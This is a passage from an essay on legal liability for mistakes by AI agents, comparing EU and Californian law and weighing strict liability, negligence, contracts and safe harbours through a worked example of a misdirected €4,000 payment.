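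The maker of the finished product is liable without proof of fault, and so is the maker of a defective component. In the payments example, the application builder would be liable, and so would the model provider if the model was defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its maker.

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an agent, this evidence might include logs, test results and records of which model version was in use. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

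The court must also presume some points in the claimant's favour unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective if the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

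The third presumption could be especially useful in claims involving AI agents, because even the developer may be unable to explain a particular action. But the same difficulty may also give the developer a defence. A maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although states can limit this defence. Courts will have to decide whether it covers an unknown fault in a model that was widely known to be unpredictable.

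The Directive covers much less than these rules might suggest. Only individuals can claim, so none of the companies among the 1,000 firms could use it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. A misdirected payment is a purely financial loss, and the two deleted databases described earlier held business data.

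A directive also needs national law to take effect between private parties. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot rely on the Directive directly against a company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Claims over older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for several years courts may first have to determine when the agent reached the market and whether an update has substantially changed it since.

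### The missing directive and the AI Act

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to address some of the remaining losses. It would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone with a purely financial loss therefore has to rely on contract or on national rules about fault, which differ between member states.

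The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the provider of the payments agent would be the application builder. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems, but that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

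Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and security, keep technical documents, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign competent people to supervise it. These duties have not begun, and the payments agent will probably be exempt from them. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving builders information about the model. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

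The Act may still affect compensation indirectly, because a company that breaks a mandatory safety rule can trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. But an injured person can't rely on the Act's high-risk duties for this until those duties begin.

### "Solely responsible"

Companies can also try to use contracts to decide who pays. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated Commercial Terms of a large, unnamed AI provider, which make a business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake.

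Such a term may work between the provider and its customer. In the payments example, the customer is the application builder, which might have to bear the cost of the model's errors. It could then put a similar term in its contracts with the 1,000 firms. But California does not enforce a term that excuses a company from liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, and German courts generally reject standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

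A term of this kind does not bind anyone who never agreed to it, so a supplier harmed by the agent's error can still sue the provider if the law gives it a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, even if that person agreed to the contract.

The provider could at most ask its customer to reimburse it afterwards. It would normally need an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to cover the provider's losses. A statement that the customer is "solely responsible" may not be clear enough to count as one. Even with an indemnity, the provider can't recover more than the customer is able to pay. If outsiders win $100 million from the provider and the customer has $5 million, the provider bears at least $95 million.

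### One wrong payment in California and in Germany

The agent sent $4,000 to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, and that supplier then went bankrupt. The bank probably owes nothing, because it carried out the order it received. Who bears the loss depends more on contracts than on any law about AI.

| Claim | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid supplier against the firm | Strong: the firm still owes the $4,000 | Strong: the debt remains, with interest for late payment |
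| Firm against the bankrupt supplier | Valid, but the firm may recover little | The same |
| Firm against the application builder | Depends on the contract and any limit on damages; AB 316 removes the excuse that the agent acted alone | Depends on the contract; if the firm proves a breach, the builder must show that it was not at fault |
| Firm against the model provider | Weak: no contract and a purely financial loss | Weak for the same reasons; the Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss |
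| Unpaid supplier against the builder or the model provider | Weak: no contract and a purely financial loss | Weak for the same reasons |
| Firm against the clerk | Weak for an ordinary mistake | Weak for a slight mistake; stronger for gross negligence |

The firm therefore pays twice and can recover the second $4,000 only if its contract with the builder allows it. A lawyer could easily cost more than that, so many firms would not try to recover it. If the same fault hit all 1,000 firms, they would lose $4 million in total and have good reason to bring their claims together.

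The result changes if the harm isn't purely financial. Suppose one of the German firms is a freelance designer who runs the agent on her home computer, and while tidying old invoices it permanently deletes her family photographs. If German law follows the Directive, the builder could be liable for the cost of restoring them whatever her contract says, and so could the model provider if a defect in the model caused the deletion. A designer in California would probably have to rely on her contract with the builder, which may limit damages to the fees she has paid. If the agent had deleted only her clients' designs, the German designer would also have to rely on her contract.

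## How should liability be divided among provider, deployer and user?

Under existing law, the loss from an agent's mistake often stays with the party whose contract protects it least. Economists instead start by asking which liability rule would lead each party to take the precautions that are worth the cost.

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. He concluded that it should place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, considers this a useful starting point, though he disagrees with much of the rest of the book.

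Suppose each firm's payments agent has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs outsiders €1 million, which they can recover in court. The model provider can cut the chance to 0.6% with a fix that costs €500 per firm. The firm can have a second employee approve large payments, which costs €3,000 a year and prevents 60% of the failures that would otherwise occur.

| Precautions | Chance of failure | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
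|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Provider's fix | 0.6% | €500 | €6,000 | €6,500 |
| Firm's second sign-off | 0.4% | €3,000 | €4,000 | €7,000 |
| Both | 0.24% | €3,500 | €2,400 | €5,900 |

The total cost is lowest with both the fix and the sign-off. The provider looks like the cheapest cost avoider because each euro spent on the fix alone prevents €8 of expected loss, compared with only €2 for the sign-off alone. But neither party can prevent the accident by itself here, and Calabresi's idea assumes that either can, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field.

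The clerk who starts the agent hardly matters in this calculation, because she could not pay €1 million and the firm can train and supervise her. Someone who runs an agent at home for her own purposes is both deployer and user.

### When one party pays for everything

If the provider must pay for every failure, it will make the fix, which costs €500 and saves it €4,000 in expected payments. The firm owes nothing either way, so it saves €3,000 by skipping the sign-off. The total cost is then €6,500 instead of €5,900, a difference of €600,000 a year across 1,000 firms. If the firm must pay for every failure, it will add the sign-off, but the provider has no reason to make the fix, and the total cost is €7,000.

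No fixed split of losses would lead the firm to adopt the sign-off and the provider to make the fix. Once the fix is in place, the sign-off costs €3,000 and prevents €3,600 of expected loss. A firm that bears half the loss would save only €1,800, and it would have to bear at least 83% for the sign-off to pay for itself. Once the sign-off is in place, the fix prevents €1,600 of expected loss, and the provider would have to bear at least 31% for the fix to pay for itself. The two minimum shares add up to more than 100%.

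The division of liability has to depend on what each party did. Suppose the firm pays if it skipped the sign-off, and the provider pays otherwise. A firm that skips it saves €3,000 but faces an expected bill of €6,000. The provider, expecting firms to be careful, spends €500 to cut its expected bill from €4,000 to €2,400. Shavell's survey similarly finds that several versions of negligence and strict liability lead both an injurer and a victim to take the right amount of care, provided the courts set the standard correctly.

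Courts may find that difficult. With the fix in place, the sign-off is worth its cost only if it works and a failure costs more than about €833,000. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the sign-off would cost €3,000 a year and prevent €816 of expected loss, so a court that treated sign-offs as ordinary care would be making firms spend more than they save.

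### How much to use a risky tool

Even with both precautions, outsiders can expect to lose €2,400 a year per firm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives a reason to think negligence rules allow too much risky activity. Under a negligence rule, people who take reasonable care don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so they ignore those accidents when deciding how much of the activity to do. For example, careful taxi drivers can leave the cost of the remaining injuries to pedestrians out of their fares. Fares are then too low, so passengers take too many rides and more pedestrians get hurt.

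Suppose an agent is worth €4,500 a year to a firm before the cost of precautions. After €3,500 for precautions, the provider and the firm are €1,000 better off together. But outsiders lose €2,400 on average, so using the agent does more harm than good. Under negligence, no one who took the precautions has to pay for that loss, so the firm uses the agent anyway. Under strict liability, someone in the chain has to pay the €2,400. The full cost of the agent rises to €5,900, more than it is worth, and the firm gives it up. The same reasoning applies to how many payments a firm lets the agent handle, which a court would find hard to judge as careful or careless.

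Strict liability has a similar weakness with victims, who have less reason to limit their own exposure if they expect compensation. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. This is probably a minor drawback for payments agents, since a supplier can do little to avoid customers that use one.

### When contracts repair a bad rule

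The provider and the firm deal with each other, directly or through the application builder, so they can negotiate terms that offset a bad liability rule. If the provider bears all the liability, the sign-off saves the provider €3,600 and costs the firm €3,000. A €3,300 discount for firms that adopt the sign-off leaves each side €300 better off, as long as the provider can check that the sign-off happens. The builder could make checking easy by having the software refuse large payments without two approvals.

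If the firm bears all the liability, it should be willing to pay extra for a model with the fix, but only if it can tell which model has it. Shavell gives the example of diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. Restaurants can't charge more for better hygiene, so none spends more on it. A firm choosing between two models may be in the same position as the diners.

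The fix may also be a single change to the shared model that costs €500,000. No single firm would pay for it, although 1,000 firms with sign-offs would together save €1.6 million a year. A provider could recover the cost through its prices if customers believed in the benefit.

A contract can also make things worse for people outside it, because the provider and the builder both gain if they can pass liability to a company too poor to pay.

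### Strict liability for developers

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way to govern the most advanced AI. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants to treat developing frontier AI the same way.

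His best argument is that a victim suing for negligence must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible when even experts do not know how to make a model safe. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for new precautions, including ones no court would have thought of.

For payments agents, the proposal without any defence for the provider produces the fix but not the sign-off. Courts may also refuse to apply strict liability if most firms use agents, because they generally reserve it for activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. Shavell's earlier argument supports the same conclusion, because the harm that remains after reasonable care does not shrink when an activity becomes common.

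Strict liability for agents alone could also favour a more dangerous alternative. Suppose a clerk's unavoidable errors cost outsiders €3,000 a year and nobody has to compensate them, while an agent's errors cost outsiders €2,400 and the provider must compensate them. A firm might then keep the clerk because her errors cost it nothing.

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil's most controversial idea is to account for them by adding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to smaller cases that came from the same kind of risk. Suppose a developer worth €10 billion might cause a €100 billion disaster, which would leave €90 billion unpaid. If 100 smaller incidents happen for every such disaster, adding €900 million to the damages in each would make the developer face the full expected cost. But a court would have to guess the ratio, and if it were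 1,000 to one, the right addition would be €90 million.

A developer could also respond by preventing the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this danger in an exchange under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research. He replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but nobody knows how to measure this effect for AI.

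### The same standard as for a person

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that much of the law depends on what someone intended or knew. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape liability by having a program do what an employee would have been liable for. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and judge the people behind the program by objective standards, whatever they knew.

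The law sometimes protects people who meant no harm, because a stricter rule would discourage valuable conduct such as speaking about public figures. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking. Their central principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A firm whose AI agent manages clients' money would still owe them the same high standard of care as a human trustee.

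Their approach would help with computer intrusions that no person intended, where current law is weakest. It also gives each company in the chain a duty that fits its role. The developer must design and test with care, and a user must take reasonable steps to check the output, at least until models are reliable enough to trust.

The proposal leaves open how strict the objective standard should be. Ayres and Balkin allow for negligence, strict liability or the highest level of care, depending on the setting. If courts choose negligence, both precautions in the example are worth taking, but outsiders bear the remaining €2,400. Because agents are so unpredictable, Kolt doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm. He also warns that although holding specialised agents to a higher standard seems fair, it could lead the richest developers not to build them and leave the work to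 less capable companies.

### Employers, shared bills and safe harbours

A simpler version of the same principle would treat the deployer as the agent's employer. If the agent does something that would be careless in a clerk, the deploying firm pays, even if it chose and supervised the agent well. The firm decides how much work to give the agent and profits from that work, and the victim usually knows which firm to sue. But in the example, this rule produces only the sign-off, unless the firm can also bargain for the fix.

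Joint liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any company that shares responsibility, and that company can then claim part of it back from the others. If one of them is bankrupt, the others bear the shortfall instead of the victim. The drawbacks are a second round of litigation and the risk that a rich provider pays for a poor firm's carelessness. The later claims will lead both provider and deployer to take precautions only if each one's share depends on which precautions it failed to take.

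Sometimes nobody can establish whose error caused the loss. Suppose the loss is €1 million and the evidence gives a 40% chance that the error was the provider's, 35% the builder's and 25% the firm's. If the victim must show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss, none of them pays. Shavell's survey describes an alternative in which each pays in proportion to the probability, here €400,000, €350,000 and €250,000. This rule gives the right incentives only if courts can estimate the probabilities.

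Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, consider the human and machine contributions to a harm too entangled to separate, and would instead use strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. That would spare victims a long dispute. But investigators can often separate the causes by rerunning an agent with one thing changed, and a scheme that charged every company the same amount regardless of its conduct would remove the reason to take precautions.

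A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Ayres and Balkin suggest something like this for copyright, where a court would consider whether an AI company had done enough to reduce risk instead of examining each output. A safe harbour gives companies certainty, which is especially useful to a small firm that wants to know what to do. But companies may do no more than the standard requires. A protected provider would have no financial reason to spend a further €100 to prevent €500 of harm. Trout and colleagues object to blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which they regard as a crude substitute for liability insurance. A milder version could spare certified companies punitive damages but leave them liable for the actual loss.

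### Three hard cases

| Rule | Precautions in the example | Loss exceeds defendant's wealth | Open model | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the provider | Fix only | Needs insurance | Weak after release | Protects it |
| Objective standard based on reasonable care | Both, if courts judge care well | Still needs insurance | Reaches those who run or host it | Fair if duties are modest |
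| Employer-like liability for the deployer | Sign-off only | Weak, as many deployers are small | Works if someone can find the deployer | Harsh |
| Joint liability, with later claims based on conduct | Both, if courts judge care well | Better, if one company can pay | Often leaves only the deployer | Protects it if it was careful |
| Safe harbour | Those in the standard | Victim may get nothing | Hard to certify modified copies | Clear duties |

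The table assumes that the companies do not bargain over precautions.

**Losses beyond the defendant's wealth.** Like the uninsured builder with $5 million in assets, a firm may have too little to lose for a worthwhile precaution to pay for itself. If the provider has made the fix and the firm is strictly liable for the remaining harm, the sign-off pays for itself only if the firm has at least €833,000 to lose. Under negligence, €500,000 is enough, because a firm that takes care owes nothing. This is an advantage of negligence, but it leaves the victims of a careful firm with nothing.

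Weil would require insurance, with the minimum cover increasing with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities (talk announced by Harvard College, 2026). Trout and colleagues describe a proposal to make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. Like a mutual insurer, this would give developers a reason to police one another. Kolt would allocate liability by both the ability to prevent harm and the resources to pay for it. These criteria can conflict, since a small firm may be best placed to stop a wrong payment but least able to cover the loss.

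**Open models.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can no longer fix or withdraw it. Strict liability could still influence the decision to publish. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* reports that the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended strict liability for malicious use of openly released weights. But a developer that gives a model away can't raise its price to cover the expected harm, so it might stop publishing. That would be a loss for defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open model to investigate the attack on its systems.

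Liability for those who run the model or host it for others seems more workable. Ayres and Balkin would hold hosts to a duty of reasonable care. However, no liability rule can be enforced against an operator nobody can identify.

A small deployer, such as a firm with ten employees, can set a payment limit and check its supplier list, but it can't test a model for hidden faults, so making it pay for those faults would not reduce them. Shavell's analysis supports strict liability for the seller in this situation. The price then includes the expected harm, so the buyer can decide sensibly without knowing the risk. He adds that a seller should not escape liability by arguing that the buyer accepted the risk. A contract that makes the customer "solely responsible" has much the same effect as that argument.

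For payments agents, the most promising approach lets victims collect from the provider without proving fault, and lets the provider recover the money from the deploying firm if that firm skipped a reasonable precaution. Both then have a reason to take care, and the price of the agent covers the harm that still occurs. The provider also has a reason to check on customers too poor to repay it. This approach depends on courts setting sensible duties for firms, and it works badly for open models.

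Liability alone may not be enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares it with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run. AI companies know more about their agents than regulators do, which favours liability. But losses could be too large for those responsible to pay, and some harm may never be traced to them, both of which favour regulation.

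### Does liability make companies safer?

The evidence on whether liability reduces accidents comes from other fields. Posner cites studies that found that liability for negligence reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly by raising careless drivers' insurance premiums. In his survey, Shavell is more doubtful about cars because drivers already fear injury and prosecution, so lawsuits may add little deterrence. A model provider suffers no injury when an agent pays the wrong supplier, so liability might matter more to it than to a driver, but this is only an inference.

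Workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, is a closer precedent for strict liability. Calabresi thought it had greatly reduced accidents. Posner replies that its systematic effect, if any, is unclear, and that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful.

Liability can also discourage companies from learning from their failures. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, fear of lawsuits leads companies to suppress the findings of investigations, because a written account could be used to prove negligence. Strict liability should weaken this motive, since the victim does not need to prove carelessness. Punitive damages would restore it if they depended on how careless the company was.

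Liability gives injurers little reason to prevent losses that are too small to sue over. In Shavell's example, a victim would have to spend 200 to sue over a harm of 100. The victim does not sue, so the injurer does not take a precaution that costs 1 and would prevent 99% of the harm. The misdirected $4,000 payment is a similar case, so even a well-designed liability rule may do little to prevent such errors unless victims combine their claims.

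The rest of the case for any of these rules is theoretical. Shavell's 1980 model assumes that using the courts costs nothing and that nobody is risk-averse, and the payments example also leaves out court costs and risk aversion. None of the studies Posner cites concerns AI agents. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously might eventually provide some evidence, but companies tend to sell the same agents in every state. Any improvement could therefore appear outside California too, and a comparison with the rest of the country could miss it.
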